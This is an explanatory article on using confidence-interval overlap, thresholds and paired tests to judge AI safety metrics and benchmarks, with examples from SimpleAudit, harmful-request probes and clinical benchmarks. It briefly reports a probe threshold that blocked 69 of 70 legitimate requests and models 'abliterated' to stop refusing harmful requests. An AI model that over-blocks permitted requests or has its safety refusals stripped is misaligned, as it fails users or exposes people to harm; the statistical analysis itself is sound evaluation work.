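# Confidence-interval overlap as a test for separating safe from failing AI behaviour

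## Confidence intervals, score distributions and thresholds

Confidence-interval overlap is a rule of thumb for judging whether a measurement distinguishes two groups. In tests of AI systems, an evaluator uses one metric to score a set of examples of the target (acceptable) behaviour and a set of examples of the failure behaviour that the metric should catch. The evaluator then calculates each set's average score and a 95% confidence interval around it. If the intervals do not overlap, the evaluator concludes that the metric works and sets a pass mark between them. The procedure's weak point is that a confidence interval describes an average, while a pass mark often has to classify individual cases.

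*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations, such as a Norwegian public agency, that must compare language models for safety without a labelled benchmark. One AI model plays the user and probes the model under test over several turns. Another grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool combines the grades from eight scenarios into a run score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. To test whether the score responds to safety at all, Gautam and colleagues ran the tool on safety-trained models and on "abliterated" versions of them, which no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. They did ten safe and ten abliterated runs at each of three model sizes. At the smallest and largest sizes, every safe run scored above every abliterated run. At the middle size, one safe run scored among the abliterated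 ones.

Gautam and colleagues use the scores to compare models and set no pass mark. Suppose the agency wants one anyway. At the middle size, 98% of the possible pairs of one safe and one abliterated run are in the right order, so the stray safe run scores below roughly two of the abliterated runs. Any pass mark must then either reject that safe run or let those abliterated runs through. Because the metric is meant to detect failure, a failing case counts as a positive. A false positive is an acceptable case that the threshold rejects, and a false negative is a failing case that it lets through. Passing the test leads to a promotion, which means that a system moves to wider use or a metric moves from provisional to decisive. A false promotion is one given to something that belongs to the failing group.

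Ten runs per group also leave considerable uncertainty. If a pass mark fixed in advance stops all ten failing runs, the true share of failing runs that would wrongly pass could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### What the error bars measure

The target distribution and the failure distribution describe how individual scores are spread in the two groups, and the standard deviation measures how wide each spread is. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of cases lie within two standard deviations of the average. The standard error measures how much the average itself would vary across repeated samples. For independent cases, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

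*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar averages 106 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 30. About 95% of individuals should fall between 46 and 166. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5, so the confidence interval for the average runs from 96 to 116. A reading of 140 is ordinary for a person in this population, even though it lies far outside the confidence interval. With four times as many people, the interval would be half as wide, but a reading of 140 would be no more unusual.

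The "95%" describes the method that produces the interval: over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals cover the true average. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?*, the economist Milton Friedman asked Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the theory, in 1937 whether this meant that a given interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Neyman said no, because the true value is a constant that any given interval either contains or does not. People still misread intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals read statistics. In one of them, about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six false statements about an interval were all false. Many researchers also expect 95% of future averages to fall inside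 the interval they have computed, but in simulations about 83% do. An evaluator who repeats a test should therefore expect the new average to fall outside the old interval about one time in six, even if the system has not changed.

### Three questions that one chart invites

A reader who sees two averages with error bars may want to know whether the averages differ, whether one of them is beyond a fixed pass mark, or which side of a threshold a single case falls on. Each question needs a different calculation.

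A test of whether two averages differ uses the gap between them divided by the standard error of that gap. 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap support the conclusion that the averages differ, and requiring no overlap is stricter than the usual 5% test.

A comparison with a fixed pass mark checks one group's interval against a single number and does not use the other group's interval. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a preprint on detectors of harmful requests, uses a condition of this form, under which a detector would count as strong on a broad task only if the lower 95% confidence bound of its AUC was at least 0.95. AUC is the probability that a random failing case scores worse than a random acceptable one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a measured AUC of 0.96 and a lower bound of 0.94 would not have qualified.

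Sorting individual cases depends on how the scores in each of the two groups are distributed. Confidence intervals for the group averages do not show this, so Schwarz plotted medians and percentiles of the scores and warned in the caption that these were "not confidence intervals".

Readers easily mistake a chart of confidence intervals for a chart of individual outcomes. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) described to online participants a game in which the boulder that slides farther wins. A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one 104, each with a standard deviation of 15.3, so the special boulder has a 57% chance of winning. Participants who saw 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides put that chance at 86% on average, while those who saw intervals covering 95% of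 individual slides put it at 67%. A second experiment compared this special boulder with one that had a 76% chance of winning. Among participants who saw confidence intervals, the average estimates for the two boulders differed by only 3 percentage points. Experts also make this error. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found substantial overestimates among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty who saw only the precision of the average. Charts that also showed the spread of outcomes led to more accurate estimates.

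### A worked example with 62 cases per group

Take a metric on which higher scores are worse. Acceptable cases have an average of 0 and failing cases an average of 0.5, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator scores 62 cases from each group. The standard error is 1/√62 = 0.127, and 1.96 times that is 0.249. If the sample averages match the true ones, the interval for the acceptable group runs from −0.249 to 0.249 and the interval for the failing group from 0.251 to 0.749. They no longer overlap. With 61 cases they still would. (Real sample averages wander, so 62 cases per group produce separate intervals in about half of all repetitions and 200 cases in about 99%.)

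Under the overlap rule, the metric now qualifies for a threshold, and the natural place for it is the midpoint, 0.25. That threshold rejects 40% of acceptable cases and passes 40% of failing ones, where a coin toss would get 50% of each wrong. The two distributions share 80% of their area, and the AUC is 0.64. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. Catching 95% of failing cases would require lowering the threshold to −1.14, which would reject 87% of acceptable cases.

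Collecting more data makes the two groups look more clearly separated on the chart, but it doesn't make the threshold more accurate. With 6,200 cases per group, each interval extends only 0.025 to either side of its average, leaving a gap of 0.45 between the intervals. The two distributions still share 80% of their area, the AUC is still 0.64, and a threshold at the midpoint still misclassifies 40% of each group, because all three figures depend on how individual scores are distributed, which doesn't change with the number of cases measured.

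A threshold can be applied to one output, one run, or the average of many runs, and its error rate depends on which. Suppose each group consists of independent runs of a single system, and the evaluator compares the average of 62 fresh runs with the midpoint. That average has a standard deviation of 0.127, and the error rate is about 2.5%, compared with 40% for single runs. If the 62 cases come from 62 different systems, the 2.5% figure no longer applies, because rerunning one system many times estimates that system's own average rather than its group's.

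SimpleAudit shows how much it matters on a real metric whether the unit is a single run or an average of several. A single run of a safe model typically lay 8.3 points from the average of its ten runs. Gautam and colleagues report that the gap shrinks to 0.9 points for an average of nine runs, but this understates the error because those nine runs are among the ten in the reference average. By the square-root rule, an average of nine new runs would typically miss the model's true average by about 3 points.

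### How far apart the groups must be

The figures in the example all follow from the standardised difference, d, which is the distance between the two averages divided by the common standard deviation. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For two normal groups with equal spread, and d positive:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

midpoint error = Φ(−d/2)

The midpoint between the averages is d/2 standard deviations from each, so the tail of each group on the wrong side has area Φ(−d/2). The shared area consists of those two tails, which explains the factor of 2. The AUC is the probability that a random acceptable case's score minus a random failing case's score is above zero. This difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, in units of the common standard deviation. None of these formulas depends on the number of cases, but the confidence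 intervals are separate exactly when each group has more than (3.92/d)² cases.

An evaluator can start with the highest error acceptable for the decision and solve for d. A midpoint error of 5% requires d/2 = 1.645, so d must be about 3.3. An error of 1% requires d/2 = 2.326, so d must be about 4.65.

| Standardised difference d | Shared area | AUC | Midpoint error in each group | Cases per group for separate 95% intervals |
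|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.57 | 45% | 246 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 62 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.76 | 31% | 16 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.92 | 16% | under 10 |
| 3.29 | 10% | 0.99 | 5% | under 10 |
| 4.65 | 2% | 0.9995 | 1% | under 10 |

An AUC of 0.92 sounds strong, yet it goes with an error of about one case in six.

Schwarz's detectors can be used to check these formulas. They are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and score each request for harmfulness. On broad test data, their AUC was between 0.996 and 0.999 for five models. On 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, the AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Under the normal model, those two values imply midpoint errors of 35% and 22%. When Schwarz reset the probes' thresholds using some of the pairs, the errors on the rest were 23 to 33%, close to the prediction.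 The original thresholds, set to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the easier data, did worse on legitimate requests, and one of them blocked 69 of the 70. The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83 to 93% of pairs, but a filter that scores one request at a time cannot use that ordering.

Real scores are often skewed, or more spread out in one group than in the other, and the shortcuts can then fail badly. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated such cases and found that the overlap formula gives biased answers when the spreads differ. In one scenario, two normal groups have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 5. Because d is zero, the formula puts the overlap at 100%, while the true shared area is about 35%. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* gives a general definition that doesn't assume normal distributions,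 in which the overlap is the area under the lower of the two densities at each score. Half of that area is the lowest average error that any decision rule based on the score can reach, if both groups count equally. In the 62-case example this minimum is 40%, so no other cut-off would give a lower average error.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

In one sense, a metric is calibrated if someone has checked its scores and threshold against examples of known status. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated music, uses a separate calibration set to choose the threshold for each detector that catches the most positives with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. That threshold then stays fixed for the final test. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) calibrates the scale itself by adjusting the scores that AI models give conversations until they match human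 scores on a set of anchor examples.

In the other sense, a score read as a probability is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so about 70% of cases scored 0.7 turn out positive. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses this definition for AI judges. A perfectly calibrated score can still separate acceptable from failing cases poorly. In the 62-case example, with equal numbers of acceptable and failing cases, the correct probability of failure at the failing group's average score is 53%. Even at a score of 2, which few cases reach, it is only 71%.

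Even within a single metric, scores calibrated to estimate an average well can work poorly with a threshold. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings of AI output. After recalibration, the judges' average scores were almost free of bias. But applying a cut-off of 7 to the recalibrated scores gave an estimated share of acceptable responses that was wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Fitting scores to predict an average pulls them toward the middle of the scale, so too few reach a cut-off in the upper part. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the pooled error to at most 0.1 percentage points.

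### Promoting a metric and promoting a system

Gautam and colleagues tested SimpleAudit as a metric before anyone used it to choose a model. They required that its scores separate safe from abliterated runs, depend more on the model under test than on the models that probe and grade it, and stay stable across reruns. They claim only that the instrument responds to the tested model's behaviour. An agency would still have to establish whether the score reflects safety in its particular public service.

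Choosing between ordinary candidate systems requires separate evidence, because abliterated models are an extreme kind of failure and a score that sets them apart may not separate two ordinary candidates. Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two models that a Norwegian agency might consider, and found that which one was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk.

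## How health statisticians tested the overlap rule

Medical researchers often judge whether two groups differ by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared this overlap rule with the standard test for a difference. Radean, in *The Significance of Differences Interval*, reports that a partial literature search had found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the rule.

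Schenker and Gentleman, of the US National Center for Health Statistics, showed that whenever two 95% intervals do not overlap, the standard test also finds a difference at the 5% level. But the standard test can also find a difference when the intervals overlap. The overlap rule therefore gives fewer false alarms than the standard test when the true averages are equal, but misses more real differences when they are not. Schenker and Gentleman advised against using the rule for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method.

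### Deriving the error rate

Let D be the difference between two sample averages, and SE1 and SE2 their standard errors. The 95% intervals separate when D is longer than their two facing arms, of 1.96 standard errors each, laid end to end:

D > 1.96(SE1 + SE2)

The standard test uses the standard error of D itself. When the samples are independent, the squared standard errors add up, so the standard error of D is √(SE1² + SE2²). The difference is significant at the 5% level when

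D > 1.96√(SE1² + SE2²)

SE1 and SE2 behave like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The standard test uses the length of the long side, while the overlap rule uses the sum of the two short sides, which is greater unless SE1 or SE2 is zero.

If both averages have the same standard error, SE, their 95% intervals separate once the difference between the averages, D, exceeds 3.92 SE. The standard error of D is 1.414 SE, so D must exceed 2.77 of its own standard errors (z = 2.77). If the true averages were equal, a difference at least this large would occur with probability 0.0056 (the p-value). The overlap rule therefore gives a false alarm about once in 180 comparisons, compared with once in 20 for the standard test.

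In a hypothetical clinical trial, two groups of patients average 10.0 and 15.4 on some scale, each with a standard error of 1.8. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, since one runs from 6.5 to 13.5 and the other from 11.9 to 18.9. But the difference of 5.4 has a standard error of 1.8 × √2 ≈ 2.55, so z is 5.4/2.55 ≈ 2.12 and p is about 0.034. The difference is significant at the 5% level, and a reader who relied on the overlap would have missed it.

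The rule is strictest when the standard errors are equal. *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) gives formulas for other ratios of the standard errors, and the table below is calculated from them. The fourth column shows how often the intervals would separate when the real difference is one that the standard test would detect 80% of the time.

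| Larger standard error ÷ smaller | z at which intervals separate | Separate intervals when true averages are equal | Separate intervals when the standard test detects 80% | Interval level that matches a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.56% | 51% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 57% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.1% | 69% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 3.2% | 74% | 92.7% |
| One is zero | 1.96 | 5% | 80% | 95% |

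Unequal standard errors are common in AI evaluation because known failures are scarce. If an evaluator has 2,500 ordinary outputs and 100 failing ones, and the scores in both groups have the same standard deviation, the ratio of the standard errors is 5. The last row describes a comparison with a fixed pass mark, which has no sampling error, so the overlap rule becomes an ordinary significance test at the 5% level.

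These error rates assume independent samples. If two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is √(SE1² + SE2² − 2ρ·SE1·SE2). This reaches its maximum, SE1 + SE2, when ρ is −1. Radean's derivation therefore shows that the overlap rule is never looser than the standard test, whatever the correlation. Positive correlation makes the rule much stricter. If ρ is 0.75 and the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only when z reaches about 5.5. Two models that answer the same questions usually produce positively correlated scores, so a paired test suits them better.

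### When separate intervals can mislead

Separate intervals guarantee a significant difference only if the standard errors are correct. Suppose an evaluator samples ten near-identical answers to each prompt and counts them as ten independent cases. The count is then ten times too high, so the intervals are about a third of their proper length. Two groups sampled this way, with equal true averages, would produce separate intervals in about 38% of comparisons.

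The choice of test also matters when the groups differ in size. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, states the rule only for samples of nearly equal size. Suppose one group has 100 cases with a standard deviation of 20, the other has 5 cases with a standard deviation of 2, and their averages are 7 apart. The 95% intervals do not overlap, yet a t test that assumes equal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.44, because it wrongly applies the large group's spread to the small group. A t test that allows unequal spreads gives about 0.002.

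The evaluator must also fix the groups and the comparison before seeing the scores. Moving borderline cases from one group to the other afterwards can separate almost any pair of intervals, and searching through many pairs can turn up a separation by chance. Twenty models with identical true averages form 190 pairs, and each pair has a 0.56% chance of having separate intervals, so on average about one pair will. If an evaluator tries 100 independent metrics that measure nothing relevant, the chance that at least one separates the target group from the failure group is about 43%. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, recommends a stricter standard than 5% when someone makes many comparisons or picks a pair after looking at the data.

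### Reading the amount of overlap

Cumming wanted readers to get more than a yes or no from the intervals in published charts. He measured the overlap as a fraction of the average length of the two arms that face each other. For large, equal groups, a gap of half an arm gives a p-value of roughly 0.001, intervals that just touch give 0.006, and an overlap of half an arm gives 0.038. The p-value reaches 0.05 at an overlap of 0.59 of an arm, and roughly 0.2 at a whole arm, where each average sits at the end of the other group's interval. In the clinical trial above, the overlap is 0.47 of an arm, so a reader who knew the half-arm rule would have recognised the difference as significant.

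Cumming found these benchmarks accurate enough when each sample has at least 10 cases and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other. He also tested them on proportions, which matters for AI evaluation because many results are pass rates. Intervals for proportions are often lopsided, but when two just touched, the p-value was usually between 0.005 and 0.008. In one example, the intervals for 7 out of 98 and 7 out of 400 almost exactly touch, and the p-value is 0.005. The rule worked for proportions even in very small samples, as long as neither of the two facing arms was more than about twice as long as the other.

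None of this applies to charts whose bars show standard errors. These bars extend one standard error either side of the average, about half as far as a 95% interval, but the two kinds of bar look identical. When two equal standard-error bars just touch, z is 1.41 and the p-value is 0.16. Someone who takes separate bars as proof of a difference has a false alarm rate of 16% if the bars show standard errors and 0.56% if they show 95% intervals. Cumming's rule for standard-error bars is to look for a gap of at least one standard error.

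AI developers often publish standard-error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, by human-computer interaction researcher Ian Arawjo, shows a benchmark chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its standard-error bar is separate from the others. When Arawjo widens the bars to 95% intervals, they overlap. This removes the apparent proof that GPT-5.5 is better, but it doesn't show that the models are equal. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. He also found that many developers don't label their bars clearly, so readers may be unable to tell which error rate applies.

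### Missing real harm

Statisticians call the overlap rule conservative because using it rarely leads someone to find a difference that isn't there. That is useful to someone who has to prove a difference. But for an evaluator checking whether a new version of a system has become more dangerous, the more serious mistake is to overlook a real change.

Toxicologists have faced this problem. In *Comparing median lethal concentration values using confidence interval overlap or ratio tests*, Wheeler, Park and Bailer (2006) found the overlap rule in US Environmental Protection Agency guidance on tracing toxicity in municipal wastewater. In the guidance's example, an investigator might fail to identify an industrial discharge as a source of toxicity because two intervals overlap.

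Wheeler and colleagues simulated experiments that estimate the concentration of a substance that kills half of the exposed animals. They compared the overlap rule with a direct test of the ratio between two such concentrations. When the true concentrations were equal, the overlap rule reported a difference in 0.4 to 0.5% of experiments and the ratio test in 3.5 to 4.4%. When the true difference was large enough for the ratio test to detect it about 80% of the time, the overlap rule detected it 50% of the time. To be detected in half of all experiments, a difference had to be about 40% larger under the overlap rule than under the ratio test. These last two results agree with the derivation above, which predicts a detection rate of 51% in place of 80% and a required difference 2.77/1.96 = 1.41 times as large.

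They also analysed an experiment in which other researchers exposed minnow larvae to a pollutant at two densities of algae. The lethal concentration was 16.6 (interval 15.2 to 18.0) at the lower density and 19.0 (interval 17.6 to 20.5) at the higher. The intervals overlap, but the ratio test gave a p-value of 0.014.

The same thing can happen with a model release. Suppose an evaluator tests the old and new versions of an AI system on separate samples of 1,000 cases, and the failure rate rises from 10% to 13%. The 95% intervals are 8.1% to 11.9% and 10.9% to 15.1%. They overlap, so an evaluator who relies on the rule reports no deterioration, but the standard test gives a z of 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.035. If the measured rates are accurate, the new version will produce 30,000 more failures per million cases.

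An evaluator concerned only about deterioration can use a one-sided test, which checks for a change in that direction alone and needs a z of only 1.645 for significance at the 5% level. When the usual two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a deterioration, the one-sided test has an 88% chance and the overlap rule has a 51% chance. The overlap rule needs about two-thirds more cases to reach 80%. Any of these tests can miss a real deterioration, so showing that a system has not become worse requires a different kind of test, with a margin fixed in advance.

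### An interval for the difference

The simplest fix is to calculate a single confidence interval for the difference, which for independent samples is D ± 1.96√(SE1² + SE2²). If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The interval runs from 0.4 to 10.4 in the clinical trial and from 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points for the two versions of the AI system. The AI data are therefore compatible with anything from a negligible deterioration to a serious one.

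Separate intervals for the two averages do not give that information directly. Radean warns that even when they don't overlap, the true difference may be too small to matter in practice. In the earlier example with 62 cases per group, where the intervals barely separated, the interval for the difference runs from 0.15 to 0.85 standard deviations. An evaluator who had decided beforehand that a useful metric must separate the groups by at least 0.3 standard deviations would not yet have enough evidence that this one does.

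An interval for the difference also guards against the mistake of concluding that two results differ because only one is significant. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* illustrates this with two imaginary drugs that work equally well, each tested in a trial with only a 50% chance of detecting the benefit. Half of the time, one drug will show a significant benefit and the other will not, and a careless reader will conclude that the first is better. In AI evaluation, the same reader might infer that one model is safer than another because its interval lies entirely above the pass mark while the other's crosses it, but only a comparison between the two models can support that conclusion.

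### Intervals designed for comparison

Statisticians have designed shorter intervals that just touch when the p-value is exactly 0.05, so that readers of a chart with many groups can compare them without a separate calculation for each pair. In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto traces the mathematics to the statistician John Tukey and points out that the overlap rule is not accurate for any conventional type of error bar.

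With equal standard errors, the difference between two estimates must exceed 1.96 × 1.414 SE = 2.77 SE to be significant. Intervals that extend 1.386 SE on either side of each estimate just touch at that difference, and their confidence level is 83.4%. In the clinical trial, the 83.4% intervals run from 7.5 to 12.5 and from 12.9 to 17.9, so they do not overlap, which agrees with the test.

Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, worked out the level for other ratios of standard errors and checked the method by simulation. They recommend comparing intervals where no standard test exists. They tried the method on effective doses estimated from separate experiments, a common comparison in research on insect pathogens. Wheeler and colleagues agree that overlap is a last resort, but their ratio test shows that lethal concentrations,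 a closely related quantity, could be compared directly.

The 83.4% level holds for one comparison between two independent, roughly normal estimates with equal standard errors. If one standard error is five times the other, the correct level is 90.4%, and an evaluator who uses 83.4% will find false differences about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Negative correlation between the estimates also makes false differences more frequent, while positive correlation makes the comparison too strict. Radean criticises political scientists for applying a generic level of about 83.5% without checking these conditions. On a chart of several systems with different standard errors, each pair needs its own level, so no single set of bars is exact for every pair.

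Cumming also objects that most readers will assume that any interval on a chart is a 95% interval. An 83.4% interval misses the true average about one time in six. If an evaluator compares an 83.4% interval with a fixed pass mark, a system whose true average is exactly on the mark has an 8% chance of appearing clearly above it, compared with 2.5% for a 95% interval.

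## AusClinBench and interval overlap as a pass rule

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well AI models know the current rules of Australian medical practice, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Epstein, a general practitioner and researcher at Monash University, compared models' confidence intervals with each other to decide whether two models differ. He also compared the best model's interval with a fixed pass mark to decide whether that model is good enough.

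The benchmark has 142 questions, each a short clinical scenario with one verifiable answer. Epstein tested 28 models between July and October 2026. A program marks an answer correct only if every part exactly matches the key. A model may decline to answer, which does not count as correct. Each model answers every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule. The main score is unaided accuracy, excluding five questions on which the guidelines give no clear instruction, so most scores cover 136 or 137 answers. Scores ranged from 51.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

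### The Wilson interval

If a model answers a share p̂ of n questions correctly, the textbook 95% interval for its true accuracy is

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula works badly with few questions or with scores near 0 or 100%. AusClinBench has 13 questions on the duties that the medical regulator imposes. A model that answers all 13 correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

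The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every true accuracy p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here depends on the candidate accuracy p instead of the measured score. A perfect score therefore no longer implies a standard error of zero, and the interval for 13 correct answers out of 13 runs from 77% to 100%. Solving the inequality for p gives

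centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The centre is the score that the model would have with about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones.

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 95% answers 20 questions, the number AusClinBench has on urgent symptoms. Over many repetitions, the textbook interval would contain the true accuracy only 64% of the time. This is mainly because the model would get all 20 questions right in 36% of repetitions, and the interval would then shrink to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval would contain the true accuracy 92% of the time.

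GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly. Its Wilson interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, and the textbook interval would run from 88.3% to 97.1%.

### Which models differ

Epstein calls two models separated if their Wilson intervals do not overlap, and fixed this rule before the first run. The rule separates 155 of the 378 possible pairs among the 28 models. As a check, Epstein also compared every pair using a McNemar test with a Holm correction, which separated 154 pairs.

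A McNemar test compares two models on the same questions, using only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the counts behind such tests. Its benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, gives coding agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, and an agent completes a chain if its final code passes every hidden test. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. Opus 5.5 alone completed 38, and Opus 5 alone completed 21. The test leaves out the other 221 chains, which both models completed or both failed. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining 59 chains would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 21 would occur 3.6% of the time (p = 0.036).

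Testing 378 pairs of equally good models could produce about 19 false differences. The Holm correction limits these errors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 45 pairs, as in BOBA-BENCH, the smallest must be no larger than 0.05/45, the next no larger than 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. That pair and all later ones count as not separated. This keeps the chance of even one false difference at or below 5%. McNemar tests separate 26 of the 45 pairs in BOBA-BENCH before the correction and 17 after it. The pair of Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 is not among the 17.

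Pairing usually makes differences easier to detect, and correction makes them harder to establish. Both effects appear with GPT-6 Astra Pro and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which answered 127 and 109 of the same 137 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, Gemini would have got about 8 of Astra Pro's 10 missed questions right, and the questions on which they disagreed would split 26 to 8. The p-value would be 0.003, which is significant for a single comparison but not after the Holm correction. The corrected limit for the last of the 154 separated pairs was 0.00022. Epstein reports that the two models remain separated after correction, so Gemini can have got at most two of those ten questions right. Two correct answers would give a split of 20 to 2 and a p-value of 0.00012, while three would give a split of 21 to 3 and a p-value of 0.00028, which is above the limit.

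The two counts nearly agree because these effects roughly cancel. When two intervals of equal width just touch, the difference is 2.77 standard errors in an unpaired test. In a paired test it is 2.77/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on each question. A p-value of 0.00022 requires about 3.69 standard errors. The paired value reaches 3.69 when ρ is about 0.44, so at that correlation the overlap rule and the corrected paired test are about equally strict. The Holm limit would tighten as the number of models grew, while the overlap rule would stay the same.

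The two methods could have similar totals without separating the same pairs. Epstein reports that they agree at the top of the table, but does not list the other pairs or publish the answers needed to check them. Astra Pro missed only 10 of the 137 questions, so both methods must separate it from any model that answered 100 or fewer correctly, whichever questions that model missed. The methods could disagree on pairs with closer scores.

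The BOBA-BENCH data allow a full comparison of interval overlap with significance testing. The Wilson intervals fail to overlap for 16 pairs of models, all among the 17 pairs that remain significant after the Holm correction. The extra pair is GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose intervals overlap slightly, at 43.1% to 54.8% and 32.7% to 44.0%. GPT-6.1 completed 51 chains that Opus 4.8 did not, while Opus 4.8 completed 21 that GPT-6.1 did not, which gives a p-value of 0.0005. These counts are provisional because Cuadron and Gupta warn in a later appendix that calculations in this analysis need revision before they can support claims that models differ.

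### Related questions and the size of a benchmark

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, brought several of these methods together for AI developers. Miller recommended reporting the difference between two models' scores with a paired standard error, which accounts for the correlation between them. When the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

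Miller also gave a formula for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text:

(clustered SE)² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within the same group. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test, accounting for grouping raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 280 chains in BOBA-BENCH come from only 140 software projects, but grouping mattered less there. When Cuadron and Gupta resampled whole projects, they separated 26 pairs before correction, the same number as with the McNemar tests, and 25 of the pairs were the same.

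An evaluator can also use Miller's approach to calculate how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference in score on a single question. If two models have accuracies near 85% and a correlation of 0.5, V is about 0.13. With 137 questions, they would have to differ by about 8.5 points, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,100 questions. This explains why Epstein could not rank the leaders. July and September's five highest scorers range from 82.2% to 92.7%, and neither the overlap rule nor the corrected tests separate any two of them.

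Even a test with many questions does not always settle a ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so the tests were unpaired. A paired analysis might have separated more adjacent models, so evaluators have good reason to publish results for each question.

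### Judging a benchmark by its separated pairs

Some researchers use interval overlap to judge the benchmark instead of the models. Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark built from crowdsourced questions, introduced "separability with confidence", the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. A higher share is supposed to indicate a more useful benchmark. By this measure, AusClinBench scores 41% (155 of 378 pairs) and BOBA-BENCH 36% (16 of 45).

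These percentages depend heavily on which models the evaluator includes. Adding a few very weak models creates many easily separated pairs and raises the percentage, even if the benchmark cannot distinguish the leaders. In BOBA-BENCH, seven of the ten models completed between 45% and 52% of chains, and none of the 21 pairs among them have separate intervals, so testing only those seven would have given a separability of zero. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise against comparing raw counts of separated pairs between leaderboards.

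The meaning of the measure also depends on how the researcher calculates the intervals. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used the measure to evaluate a method that shortens benchmarks by selecting questions that together activate as many different parts of a model's internal network as possible. They made 50 selections of 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, scored 17 models on them, and took the range of each model's scores as its interval. They found that the method separated more pairs of models than random selection did.

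But EffiEval tends to choose the same questions each time. In a separate check with five selections, Wang and colleagues divided the number of questions that appeared in all five by the number that appeared in at least one. For random selection, this ratio was zero.

| Benchmark | Questions common to all five EffiEval selections | Pairs separated with random selection | Pairs separated with EffiEval |
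|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 79.6% | 52.2% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.5% | 55.2% | 83.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.5% | 44.9% | 82.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 5.9% | 68.4% | 73.5% |

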